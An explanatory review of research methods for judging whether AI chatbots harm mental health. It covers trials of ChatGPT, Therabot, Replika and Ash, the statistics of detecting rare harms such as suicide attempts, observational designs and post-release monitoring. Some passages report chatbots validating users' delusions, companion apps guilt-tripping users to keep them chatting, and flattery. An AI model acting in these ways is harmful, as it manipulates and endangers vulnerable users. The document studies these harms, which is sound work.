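Morrin and colleagues want people to donate transcripts and link them to health records. They recommend collecting as little data as possible, storing names separately and keeping the data in secure research systems. Software on the user's phone could go further by extracting only a conversation's length, time and topic. This would protect privacy well, but researchers could not reread a conversation that the software had misclassified. Removing the participant's name does little to protect friends and partners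 who appear in the chats and never agreed to take part.

EMA answers arrive within seconds, so a participant who reports suicidal thoughts at two in the morning may assume that someone is reading. Researchers who ask about suicidal thoughts should have staff ready to respond at any hour. If they cannot, they should tell participants before the study starts that nobody reads the answers as they come in, and give them a number to call.

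## What trials of chatbots have found so far

Most published trials of chatbots have lasted eight weeks or less and measured loneliness or psychiatric symptoms. Their results seem to conflict on whether chatbots do harm, partly because the trials tested different products against different alternatives.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

The best-known trial of a general-purpose chatbot came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues gave US adults ChatGPT accounts running GPT-4o and asked them to chat for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The nine groups of about 109 people differed in the type of chatbot (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) and in how personal the conversations were. System prompts gave the two voices their personalities, so the voice versions differed from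 the ChatGPT the public used.

Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that interferes with the rest of life. The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of chatting, so the baseline included any dependence that had already formed.

In the randomised comparisons, neither the type of chatbot nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on the four outcomes. The companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, says that voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but only after the researchers adjusted for how long people had used the chatbot. That adjustment is risky because participants chose to spend more time with the voice versions. Someone who typed for ten minutes a day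 may have been unusually keen, while ten minutes may have been typical for a voice user. Comparing the two therefore loses some of the protection that randomisation gives against existing differences between groups.

Differences in the transcripts did not carry over to the outcomes either. A model judge flagged 14% of the engaging voice's messages for ignoring users' boundaries, for example by missing signs of discomfort, compared with 3% of messages in text. Some of this difference may only reflect the software cutting people off. A tester who saw only these figures would probably have rated the engaging voice as more dangerous, but its users did no measurably worse.

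One exploratory finding from Fang and colleagues deserves a second trial. Software randomly assigned voice users a male-sounding or female-sounding voice, and those given a voice of the opposite gender ended the month lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. This finding rests on random assignment, whereas most of the other links they report between users' traits and outcomes are only correlations. But it was one of many comparisons, so it could easily be a fluke.

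On average, participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Since every group used ChatGPT, something else could have caused both changes. The researchers mention holidays as a possible cause.

Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the trial. The rules excluded people who missed the daily task three days in a row, averaged fewer than ten messages a session, or took more than 72 hours to return a survey. Someone who stopped using the chatbot because it upset them would have broken at least one of these rules. The results therefore describe people who were willing to chat daily for a month.

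### Why heavy users did worse

Most press coverage focused on a correlation. Participants who chatted for longer ended the month lonelier, socialised less, and reported more dependence and problematic use. A Fortune headline said that ChatGPT "might be making frequent users more lonely". *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*, an article posted by the MIT Media Lab, was more careful, and reported that Fang did not want people to conclude that more use necessarily does harm. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a summary OpenAI wrote with MIT, also describes the link as a correlation.

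Nobody assigned participants to chat for longer or shorter periods, so lonely people may simply have chatted more. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which removes much of this problem but not all, because a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly. Suppose chatting has no effect, time spent chatting correlates at 0.3 with true loneliness, and a fifth of the variation in questionnaire scores is measurement error. After the adjustment, someone who chats one standard deviation more than average will still appear about 0.06 standard deviations lonelier at the end, which is more than half the margin in the running example. The adjustment also doesn't account for events during the trial, such as a break-up in the second week that makes someone both lonelier and more talkative.

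Use was also low. Participants averaged 5.3 minutes a day, barely more than the minimum, and the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes. A few extra minutes a day seem unlikely to have made people much lonelier. But such low use also means that the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

### How people used ChatGPT outside the trial

The companion report also covers ordinary use. OpenAI used automated classifiers to detect emotional signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name, in more than 3 million conversations in ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode. No one read the conversations. Many came from heavy users, meaning anyone who had been among the top 1,000 users of that mode on at least one day.

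Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed a typical sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations. Only the top tenth showed the signs regularly, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. If 1% of the users in the running example behaved like those few, a trial of 4,200 people would include about 42 of them, and serious harm to that group would barely change the average.

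The report followed heavy users for up to three months and found that some people's conversations became more emotional while others' became less so. Emotional conversations are not harmful in themselves, and OpenAI knew too little about users' lives to tell whether the chatbot caused these changes.

The two parts of the research also show how much results depend on who chooses to use a product. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice conversations as in text. When Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to voice or text, the text conversations were more emotional. The most likely explanation is that people who want company choose voice, while much of the typing is for work. A study of ordinary use alone would have suggested that voice makes conversations more emotional.

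### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a therapy chatbot developed at Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls the Therabot trial the first of a therapy chatbot built on generative AI. Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it for another four.

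Therabot users improved more than people on the waiting list. The PHQ-9 depression scores below come from The Mental Elf's independent appraisal, *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*.

| Average change in depression score | Therabot | Waiting list | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 4 weeks | −6.1 | −2.6 | 3.5 points |
| After 8 weeks | −7.9 | −4.2 | 3.7 points |

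Anxiety and concerns about weight also improved more with Therabot, and only seven people withdrew. The Therabot group improved by more than five points, the usual threshold for a meaningful change, but the difference between the groups did not exceed that threshold. After eight weeks, people on the waiting list, who did not have the chatbot, had improved about half as much as Therabot's users.

For a safety claim, the number of people who got worse matters more than the average change. The spread of scores allows a rough estimate of that number. If changes over the first four weeks followed a bell curve, about 3% of Therabot users and 10% of people on the waiting list got worse by five points or more. This is encouraging, but everyone knew which group they were in, and about 27% of participants were receiving other treatment.

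The trial tested Therabot with human supervision. Staff read every reply after Therabot had sent it and contacted participants when something was wrong. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply. According to Crisis Now, a publication about crisis care, in an emergency Therabot kept talking to the user and showed a flashing button that connected to crisis lines and 911, while a member of the care team called or texted to assess the danger.

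Heinz and colleagues therefore tested Therabot together with its staff, and nobody knows how the participants would have fared without those 28 interventions. At the same rate, a service with 10 million users would need about 2.6 million interventions. Users without a mental illness would presumably need fewer, but a company that released Therabot without the staff could not rely on this trial to show that the chatbot was safe.

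Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list cannot show whether a specialised chatbot is safer than a general one. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, used a better design for that question, randomly assigning 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, to ChatGPT, or to answering questionnaires only. But with about 62 people in each group, such a trial would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation between two groups about one time in five.

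### Trials of companion chatbots

Companion chatbots such as Replika are designed for friendship or romance, so they are a natural choice for studying chatbots' effects on loneliness. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, people chatted with Replika or played word games for at least ten minutes a day, on an average of 6.6 days a week. After three weeks, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or relationships with other people.

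The only difference was that Replika users felt a stronger desire to connect with others on days 7 and 14. This could be good if talking to Replika made them want to see their friends, or bad if it left them wanting company they did not have. A desire for contact is a surrogate outcome, and the trial found no corresponding change in people's social lives.

Other studies have found that AI companions help with loneliness. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, found that people felt less lonely straight after talking to one. It helped about as much as talking to a stranger and more than watching YouTube. The effect recurred over a week of daily use but did not build up. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) describes a six-week study in which students with a wellness companion became less lonely than students without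 one.

In the UBC trial, texting another student reduced loneliness and texting a chatbot did not. De Freitas objects that the students paired with a person had met that person briefly beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Both could matter. The trial also may not conflict with findings that chatbots reduce loneliness, since a chat can comfort someone for an evening and leave them just as lonely two weeks later.

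### Why uncontrolled studies make products look better

There have been two longer or larger studies of the mental-health chatbot Ash. Its maker's staff helped write both, and neither had a control group.

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 US adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety for up to a year. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79, and the improvements lasted to twelve months. At six weeks, 5 of the 217 people who responded had become clearly more depressed.

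Some of this improvement would have happened anyway because of regression to the mean. Depression scores go up and down, and the study admitted people only if their depression or anxiety score was at least 10. Some of them were having an unusually bad fortnight, and their next score would probably have been lower even if they had done nothing. The expected fall is

(1 − *r*)(*S* − *P*)

where *S* is the average score of the people selected, *P* is the average among everyone who might have been selected, and *r* is the correlation between scores on the two dates. The selected group averaged 15.45 on the PHQ-9. If everyone who responded to the advertisements averaged 11, and the correlation over ten weeks was 0.6, scores would fall by about 1.8 points with no treatment. People also tend to look for help when life is at its worst, and many then recover without it.

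Hull and colleagues acknowledge that their study had no control group but argue that Ash's users improved by more than control groups usually do. But if the 0.93 is in standard deviations of the starting scores, Ash's users improved by about 4.6 points in ten weeks, and people on Therabot's waiting list, who had also responded to advertisements on Meta's platforms, improved by 4.2 points in eight. The two groups were not identical, but the comparison suggests that nearly all of the improvement among Ash's users could have happened without Ash.

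The twelve-month result does not show the effect of a year of use either, because only 35% of participants used Ash at all in the second half of the year. The company was also presumably updating the product during the 16 months of data collection.

Selective dropout is the other problem. Suppose half of an app's users get better by two points and the other half get worse by two points, so the average change is zero. If 80% of those who improved but only 40% of those who got worse answer the final survey, it will show an average improvement of 0.67 points. Hull and colleagues included only people who had completed at least one follow-up. They found no significant sign that missing scores affected their results, but such checks can use only what the researchers knew about the people who left.

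Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI*, studied 1,284 new users of Ash who answered surveys at the start and after four weeks. Sleep, relationships and satisfaction with life improved by 0.20 to 0.26 standard deviations, and participants left home slightly more often. The median participant spent 84 minutes a day in Ash, which is not typical of app users, although this may include time when the app was open but idle. People who disliked Ash or felt worse after using it would be unlikely to use it this much for a month and then fill in a survey.

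The study also looked at whether chatbots that flatter people might harm them by giving them an inflated idea of themselves. Van Swearingen and colleagues asked users how far they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 4, that "I have special abilities that others do not". The average answer hardly changed, but it could miss a serious problem in a few people. If one user in 100 had moved up two steps and nobody else had changed, the average would have risen by only 0.02, and the data cannot rule out a rise that small.

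### Does chatbot use cause loneliness, or loneliness chatbot use?

Researchers disagree about whether time with a chatbot displaces time with people or people who are already isolated turn to chatbots. The surveys that have followed users of companion chatbots for a year do not resolve this disagreement.

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. How much people used chatbots at the start did not directly predict their well-being at the end. People still using chatbots heavily at the second survey were worse off and spent less time with others in person. The researchers regard this as support for displacement, the idea that chatbot use replaces time with people. However, they measured later chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same survey, so the data do not show which came first. Someone who lost touch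 with friends during the year could have become unhappy and turned to Character.AI as a result. The estimated paths from early use to lower well-being were also tiny, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations.

Correlations between use and well-being change direction from one study to another. Heavier users did worse in the MIT and OpenAI trial. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, loneliness fell more among people who sent more messages, and in both Ash studies people who used the app more improved more. People who find a therapy app useful tend to keep using it, and people who are having a bad month may spend more time with any chatbot, so these correlations don't show that ChatGPT is harmful or that Ash is helpful.

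The best evidence that chatbot use causes loneliness is the trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people randomly assigned to two weeks without AI assistants ended up less lonely than the control group. It is hard to explain that result by saying that lonely people choose to chat more, but the trial tested a short break from general assistants rather than years with a companion chatbot. Loneliness and chatbot use could also cause each other, if lonely people turn to chatbots and then see less of their friends.

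Researchers could learn more by randomising how much people use a companion chatbot. De Freitas describes an audit of five companion platforms, all of which put emotional pressure on users who tried to leave, for example by making them feel guilty. This pressure kept people chatting for longer. A company could remove it for a random half of its users and see whether they chatted less and became less lonely. This would show the effect of removing the pressure, but it would not isolate the effect of chatting less, because the pressure may itself be bad for people.

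### Which safety claims these studies could support

None of these studies appears to have set a non-inferiority margin in advance. The last column gives the strongest claim each design could support if the results were precise enough.

| Study | Version and comparator | Length | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | ChatGPT with GPT-4o; other settings of the same chatbot | 4 weeks | An engaging voice does not make adults who keep chatting much lonelier than text does |
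| Heinz and colleagues | Therabot with staff reading every reply; waiting list | 8 weeks | The staffed service does not worsen average depression in adults who seek help |
| *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* | Replika; word games | 3 weeks | Short daily chats do not make adults much lonelier than word games do |
| UBC | A supportive chatbot; texting a student, or a journal | 2 weeks | Daily texting does not make students much lonelier than a journal does |
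| Zhao and colleagues | 36 AI services; no access to them | 2 weeks | None in favour of safety, since loneliness fell without AI |
| Hull and colleagues; Van Swearingen and colleagues | Ash; none | 12 months; 4 weeks | None about what would have happened without Ash |
| *Living with AI Companions* | Character.AI; none | 12 months | None about cause |

The trial by Zhao and colleagues most closely resembles the running example, because it compared using AI with not using it. Its estimate is exactly at the 0.1 margin, so it could not support the developer's claim.

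Several of the tested versions are also out of date. OpenAI has replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and a newer model might be less flattering or more engaging. Replacing a model can itself hurt people. De Freitas reports that users' Reddit posts became sadder and showed more signs of poor mental health after Replika removed erotic role-play and after OpenAI introduced GPT-5. A trial that keeps participants on one version cannot detect this kind of harm.

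### What remains untested

None of these trials assigned people to use a chatbot for longer than eight weeks. That may be too short to detect some harms, such as losing a friend over the course of a year because a chatbot is always there to talk to. The only studies that lasted a year had no control group.

Both OpenAI studies also excluded people who said they were under 18, and the first Ash study admitted only adults. But in a survey of 1,060 American teenagers cited by De Freitas, 72% had used an AI companion and 13% used one every day. A third had chosen an AI companion over a person for an important or serious conversation.

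There is also little evidence about people in crisis. Hull and colleagues excluded anyone with active suicidal thoughts, a psychotic disorder or severe addiction. Chatbots could help or harm such people. De Freitas cites a study in which 3% of Replika users said the app had helped prevent them from killing themselves, but the survey could not include users who had died, and users' own reports cannot show what would have happened without the app.

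The trials were also far too small to measure the rarest harms. At the rate of suicide attempts assumed in the running example, the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial would be expected to make fewer than one attempt in total over four weeks, with or without ChatGPT.

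## How many users it takes to detect rare and severe harms

A study in which nobody comes to serious harm should be more reassuring the more people it includes.

### The rule of three

Suppose each user has the same probability *p* of suffering a particular harm, and one user's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance that a given user avoids the harm is 1 − *p*, so the chance that all *n* users avoid it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that is still plausible after a study with no cases, statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which a result that lucky would occur only 5% of the time:

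(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons as a check on reports of operations with no complications.

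To show that a harm affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 users, a developer needs to study 30,000 users and find no cases. A study the size of the MIT and OpenAI trial, with 981 people, could find no cases even if the harm affected about 1 in 330 users. At that rate, about 30,000 out of 10 million users would be harmed.

In practice, 30,000 users are too few, because a single case pushes the upper bound above the limit. If the true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the limit, a study of 30,000 people has a 78% chance of including at least one case. With one case, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer would need 47,000 users to meet the same limit. The rule also assumes that researchers notice every case and that cases don't cluster. A faulty update could harm many people in the same week, and data from 30,000 unharmed users the week before would not have predicted it.

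### Harms that also happen without the chatbot

The rule works for harms that almost never occur otherwise, such as bromide poisoning, but not for suicide attempts, which happen whether or not people use chatbots. SAMHSA (2026), the US agency for mental health and addiction services, reported from its national survey that 2.3 million adults, or 0.9%, attempted suicide in 2025. That is roughly 0.45% in six months. Researchers should therefore expect about 135 attempts among 30,000 users of a harmless chatbot, and if they found none, they most likely missed them.

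The running example has so far used a rate of 3 in 1,000 in six months, which matches the same survey's 2023 figure of 0.6% for the year. Attempts may have become more common since then, but SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* cautions that not every 2025 estimate is comparable with earlier ones. The survey also can't count people who died. At the newer rate, the 10 million users would make about 45,000 attempts in six months without the chatbot, and a 20% increase would add 9,000.

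### How large a trial of suicide attempts would have to be

For a yes-or-no outcome, the number of people needed in each group is

*n* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)(*z*<sub>α</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)² / (0.2*p*)²

Here *p* is the rate of attempts without the chatbot, and 0.2*p* is the margin, a 20% increase expressed as a difference in rates. The *z* values are 1.96 and 1.28, as in the loneliness calculation. With *p* = 0.0045, each group needs about 116,000 people. The last column of the table shows the number needed in an encouragement design where the invitation changes use for only 30% of people, which is eleven times as many.

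| Outcome | Rate in six months | People per group | With a 30-point difference in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempts, 2025 rate | 0.45% | 116,000 | 1.3 million |
| Suicide attempts, earlier assumption | 0.3% | 175,000 | 1.9 million |
| Deaths by suicide | 0.008% | 6.6 million | 73 million |

The rate for deaths is Sweden's from 2013, about 16 per 100,000 people a year. Every trial in the third column needs about 525 events per group, so rarer harms need larger trials only because it takes more people to produce that many events.

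These figures are slightly too low because the formula treats the margin as a fixed difference of 0.09 percentage points. The claim in the example is about a ratio, so researchers would also have to estimate the baseline rate from the control group, which raises the requirement from 116,000 to about 140,000.

A trial designed to test the loneliness claim, with 2,100 people per group, could reliably rule out an increase in attempts only if it more than quadrupled the usual rate. The French trial had 12,365 participants, but at the US rate they would have made about nine attempts in total during its four weeks. Paying 116,000 people $40 a week to give up a chatbot for six months would cost about $120 million.

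Much smaller trials would be enough if the chatbot prevented many attempts. If it halved them, a trial with fewer than 10,000 people per group could rule out a 20% increase. But a developer who plans a trial of that size is assuming a benefit far larger than any trial has shown.

### Experiments on a whole platform

A company with 10 million users could run a trial by releasing a new version to a random half of them six months before the other half. If 5% of users agreed beforehand to let researchers see their hospital records, the trial would have 250,000 people in each half, well above the 140,000 needed. But hospital records miss attempts that nobody treated. If they captured only half of all attempts, the requirement would double to about 280,000.

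Like any comparison of two versions, this experiment could not show whether both were harmful. To compare using the chatbot with not using it, the company could invite randomly chosen users to take a break. If the invitation changed use for 30% of them, this second experiment would need about 2.6 million people, a quarter of all users, and researchers would have to find out what happened to each one. Company figures on conversations about suicide can't replace this information, because they count conversations rather than suicide attempts.

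Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026), in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest using natural experiments instead. When a platform changes its safety filters or a government passes a law, many people's exposure changes at once for reasons unrelated to their state of mind. But an update often reaches everyone within days, which leaves no comparison group. If suicide attempts fell that month, the cause could be the new filter or the end of the exam season. A release that reached some countries months before others would be more informative.

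### How distress distorts observational studies

Without an experiment, researchers must account for confounding, above all from distress, which can lead someone both to open a chatbot and to attempt suicide. The invented figures below show how much difference confounding can make. Among a million adults, 5% are in severe distress and have a 6% risk of attempting suicide within six months. Everyone else has a 0.16% risk. The chatbot has no effect on anyone, but 40% of distressed people use it for emotional support, compared with 10% of the rest.

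| Group | People | Attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users in severe distress | 20,000 | 1,200 | 6% |
| Other users | 95,000 | 152 | 0.16% |
| **All users** | **115,000** | **1,352** | **1.18%** |
| Non-users in severe distress | 30,000 | 1,800 | 6% |
| Other non-users | 855,000 | 1,368 | 0.16% |
| **All non-users** | **885,000** | **3,168** | **0.36%** |

This harmless chatbot appears to more than triple the rate of attempts. Even if only 13% of distressed people used it, compared with 10% of the rest, attempts would look 21% more common among users, enough for the chatbot to seem to exceed the margin. Studying 100 million people would narrow the confidence interval without correcting the error.

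People who seek emotional support from AI seem to be unusually distressed. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people who used AI for emotional support, 37% reported active suicidal thoughts in the past year. In 2025, 5.3% of all US adults had serious thoughts of suicide. The survey provides the best figures, but nearly all its respondents had received a mental-health diagnosis at some time, so the gap between ordinary chatbot users and the general population is probably smaller.

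The researchers adjusted for current distress and recent suicidal thoughts when they looked for links between chatbots' behaviour and users' outcomes. This is sensible if the distress came first, but if a chatbot had made someone more distressed, adjusting for it would remove part of the harm they were looking for. A single survey can't distinguish the two cases, so researchers need to measure distress before people start using the chatbot.

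### Case-control studies

A case-control study begins with people who have already suffered the harm. Researchers might find 3,000 people treated for a suicide attempt and 3,000 similar people who had not made one, then compare how many in each group had used the chatbot in the previous month. If about 30% of people use it, those 6,000 would be enough to exclude a 20% increase in the odds, whereas a trial would need more than 230,000.

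A case-control study needs fewer people, but it does not remove the influence of distress. One remedy is to choose controls who were also in crisis, such as people who came to the same emergency department with severe depression but had not attempted suicide. That makes the groups more alike, but it would also hide some of the harm if the chatbot had helped cause the depression.

Memory and attention can bias the comparison too. After a death, relatives and police may read months of chats on the person's phone, while a control answers a question about chatbot use from memory. Company logs for both groups would solve this problem if people or their families agreed to release them.

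### New-user cohorts

In a new-user cohort, researchers follow people from the day they start using a product. A study of existing users would miss anyone who came to harm in the first weeks and then quit or died. Following new users also lets researchers record their mental health before the chatbot could have changed it.

Parikh and colleagues sketch such a study of teenagers without a previous diagnosis of depression. Researchers would measure the teenagers' chatbot use for 12 months through questionnaires and app logs, and count new episodes of depression. Excluding teenagers with a diagnosis removes some of those who turned to a chatbot because they were already ill, but many depressed teenagers have no diagnosis. Parikh and colleagues list this kind of selection among the main difficulties, along with changes to the chatbot during the year.

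A crisis may have led each new user to start on that particular day. Research on antidepressants has the same difficulty. *Effect of selective serotonin reuptake inhibitor treatment following diagnosis of depression* compared people who started an SSRI, a common type of antidepressant, within 28 days of a diagnosis with people who did not. Among 162,267 patients, those who started the drug had more suicidal behaviour. Among patients aged 6 to 17, the rate was 2.9 times as high in those who started it as in those who did not. All the patients had a diagnosis of depression, but doctors may have prescribed the drug to the ones who seemed most at risk.

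Comparing new users of one chatbot with new users of another, or of a meditation app, would reduce the problem because people in both groups had just gone looking for something. But without a comparison to non-users, the study could no longer show whether people would have been safer using neither product.

### Comparing people with themselves

A self-controlled case series includes only people who suffered the harm, and compares how often it happened to them during exposure with how often it happened at other times. Like the within-person comparisons in EMA studies, it removes the influence of anything about a person that stays the same. A case-crossover study starts with the event and looks back at exposure. It can test, for example, whether someone was more likely to have had a three-hour conversation with a chatbot on the night before a suicide attempt than on earlier nights.

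*Core Concepts* (Bots, Brown and colleagues, 2025) explains that self-controlled designs suit brief exposures and sudden events with a known date. They would work poorly for loneliness that builds up over a year, or for someone who chats for about the same amount of time every day. They also give only relative risks unless researchers know how many people were exposed. Company logs record the minute of every message, which is better exposure data than most drug studies have, but the date of a suicide attempt may be much less certain. Even in drug studies, researchers often use these designs where they don't fit. A review, *Self-controlled designs in pharmacoepidemiology involving electronic healthcare databases*, found that a third of case-crossover studies and 13% of case series failed to meet the main conditions.

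The biggest threat is again distress, which changes over time. Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021), in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour*, followed all 538,577 people aged 6 to 59 who started an SSRI in Sweden between mid-2006 and 2013. They compared each person's risk of a suicide attempt or death from month to month.

| Month | Events per 1,000 person-years | Risk compared with a year before starting | Risk compared with the month before starting |
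|---|---|---|---|
| Month before starting | 67.5 | 7.35 times | – |
| First month of treatment | 48.6 | 4.47 times | 0.62 times |
| Twelfth month after starting | 19.8 | 2.68 times | 0.37 times |

The first month of treatment looks very dangerous compared with a month from the previous year, but protective compared with the month just before treatment. Neither comparison shows what would have happened without the drug, because some people who started it at their worst would have recovered anyway. A study of people who start confiding in a chatbot could produce the same pattern, and a critic and a developer could each choose the reference month that supported their case.

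Lagerberg and colleagues concluded that SSRIs do not seem to increase suicidal behaviour at any age and may reduce it, which conflicts with the cohort's finding for young people. Randomised trials have also found more suicidal thoughts and behaviour among children and adolescents taking SSRIs, so the cohort's finding may be closer to the truth for that age group. *An Association between Initiation of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Suicide*, a case-crossover study of 5,913 suicides, found a higher risk after people started the drugs, peaking in the second week, but could not rule out unstable illness as the cause.

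The designs sometimes agree. In *Proton pump inhibitors and the risk of pneumonia*, a cohort study and a self-controlled case series gave similar results for a stomach medicine. Such agreement is useful evidence when the two methods have different weaknesses. For chatbots and suicide, all of these designs share the same weakness, so they could agree and still be wrong.

### The comparison with driverless cars

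The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock started from the US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that they were no more deadly than human drivers. A test fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing with 80% power that the cars caused 20% fewer deaths would take the same fleet 11 billion miles, or about 500 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before release.

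By June 2026, Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about 3 instead of 58). Waymo says it still hasn't driven enough to compare deaths separately.

IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute funded by US insurers, supports the general result. It covered about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 and found 81% fewer injury crashes. The institute had to read the crash reports by hand because companies had reported many minor bumps that a human driver would never report to the police. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted two other limits. Waymo's cars were not using freeways, and they often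 travelled empty, which leaves fewer people to injure.

These studies needed far fewer miles than Kalra and Paddock's 11 billion because injuries are much more common than deaths and the improvement was much larger than 20%. Chatbot developers could likewise study more common harms, such as emergency visits for self-harm, before deaths. This helps only if the more common harm rises and falls with the rarer one. Waymo also combines results from all its software versions because each version alone would have too few miles. Its figures therefore have the same limitation as those from a chatbot trial that allows updates.

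The analogy is limited because harm from conversational AI is harder to detect, attribute and measure against exposure. A robotaxi's sensors record a crash when it happens, and US rules require the company to report it, but a suicide attempt may never appear in a chat log. Investigators can also reconstruct which car hit which, whereas a suicide attempt usually has many causes. Miles are a natural measure of exposure for robotaxis, but minutes are a poor one for chat, because discussing a recipe doesn't carry the same risk as discussing despair.

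The most important difference from robotaxis is that some people turn to a chatbot because they are already in distress. Waymo can compare its cars with human drivers on the same streets, but there is no known rate of suicide attempts among equally distressed people who had no chatbot. Even for cars, the comparison depends on voluntary disclosure, because companies must report crashes but not mileage. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which chooses to publish its mileage.

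### What case reports and court cases can establish

A case report describes what happened to one person and can show how a chatbot can lead to harm. The case of the man with bromide poisoning is convincing because hardly anyone gets that illness otherwise. A transcript in which a chatbot encourages a user who later died by suicide is much weaker evidence that the person would have lived without the chatbot.

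Case reports can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported or how many users had similar conversations and came to no harm. In the running example, users would make about 45,000 attempts in six months even if the chatbot had no effect. If each user chatted on one day in ten, about 4,500 of those attempts would fall by chance on a day when the user had chatted, and some of those conversations would look harmful in hindsight.

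*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 reports from people who believed that a chatbot had harmed their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Of these, 102 contained descriptions consistent with delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Four reports described a suicide. The researchers could not verify the accounts and call their work preliminary signal detection. The reports give good reason to study delusions and to look for validation in transcripts, but people whom a chatbot had helped had no reason to respond.

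Counts based on news stories are also unreliable. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used a language model to search a public database of AI incidents for chatbots that had encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Its first estimate for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Removing duplicates and composite accounts, which describe chatbots' general tendencies rather than individuals, left three cases and a count of four harms. Most of the matching incidents had become known through reports of physical self-harm or through lawsuits, so harms that led to neither would rarely be counted.

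Lawsuits can produce better evidence about a single case than a newspaper or a survey can. A court can order a company to hand over complete chat logs and internal documents, and witnesses testify under oath. This may reveal what the chatbot wrote, which safeguards failed, and whether the company knew of the danger. US civil courts usually decide cause by asking whether the product more likely than not contributed to that person's harm. Even a clear verdict doesn't show how often such harm occurs, and a settlement may leave the cause undecided too. Lawyers also choose cases they think they can win, and people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide have no reason to sue.

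## Monitoring after release and testing again after updates

A developer who waits for lawsuits and news stories will learn about harm months late, without knowing how common it is. Monitoring can reveal harm earlier and more completely, and it can show when an update has made older evidence unreliable.

### How a monitoring system works

The developer draws a random sample of users each week and collects everything they wrote. Sampling conversations instead would count heavy users many times. A random sample contains few serious cases, so the developer also needs a separate sample of conversations more likely to contain them, such as very long ones, and should exclude this second sample when calculating rates.

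A classifier, usually a language model, then scores each conversation for signs of risk, such as suicidal planning, and flags those above a cutoff. Anthropic's *Protecting the well-being of our users* (December 2025) describes a classifier that runs during the chat and, when it detects possible suicidal thoughts, makes Claude.ai show a banner with links to helplines. It also flags fiction about suicide, which is sensible for a banner but would inflate a count of people at risk. What a classifier flags also depends on the question it is given. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that a model asked to find a problem in every conversation will find one, however small, unless it can answer "nothing notable".

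Clinicians next read some of the flagged and unflagged conversations without knowing which version wrote the replies. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) show why this step is necessary in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm, and checked every message that a model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts.

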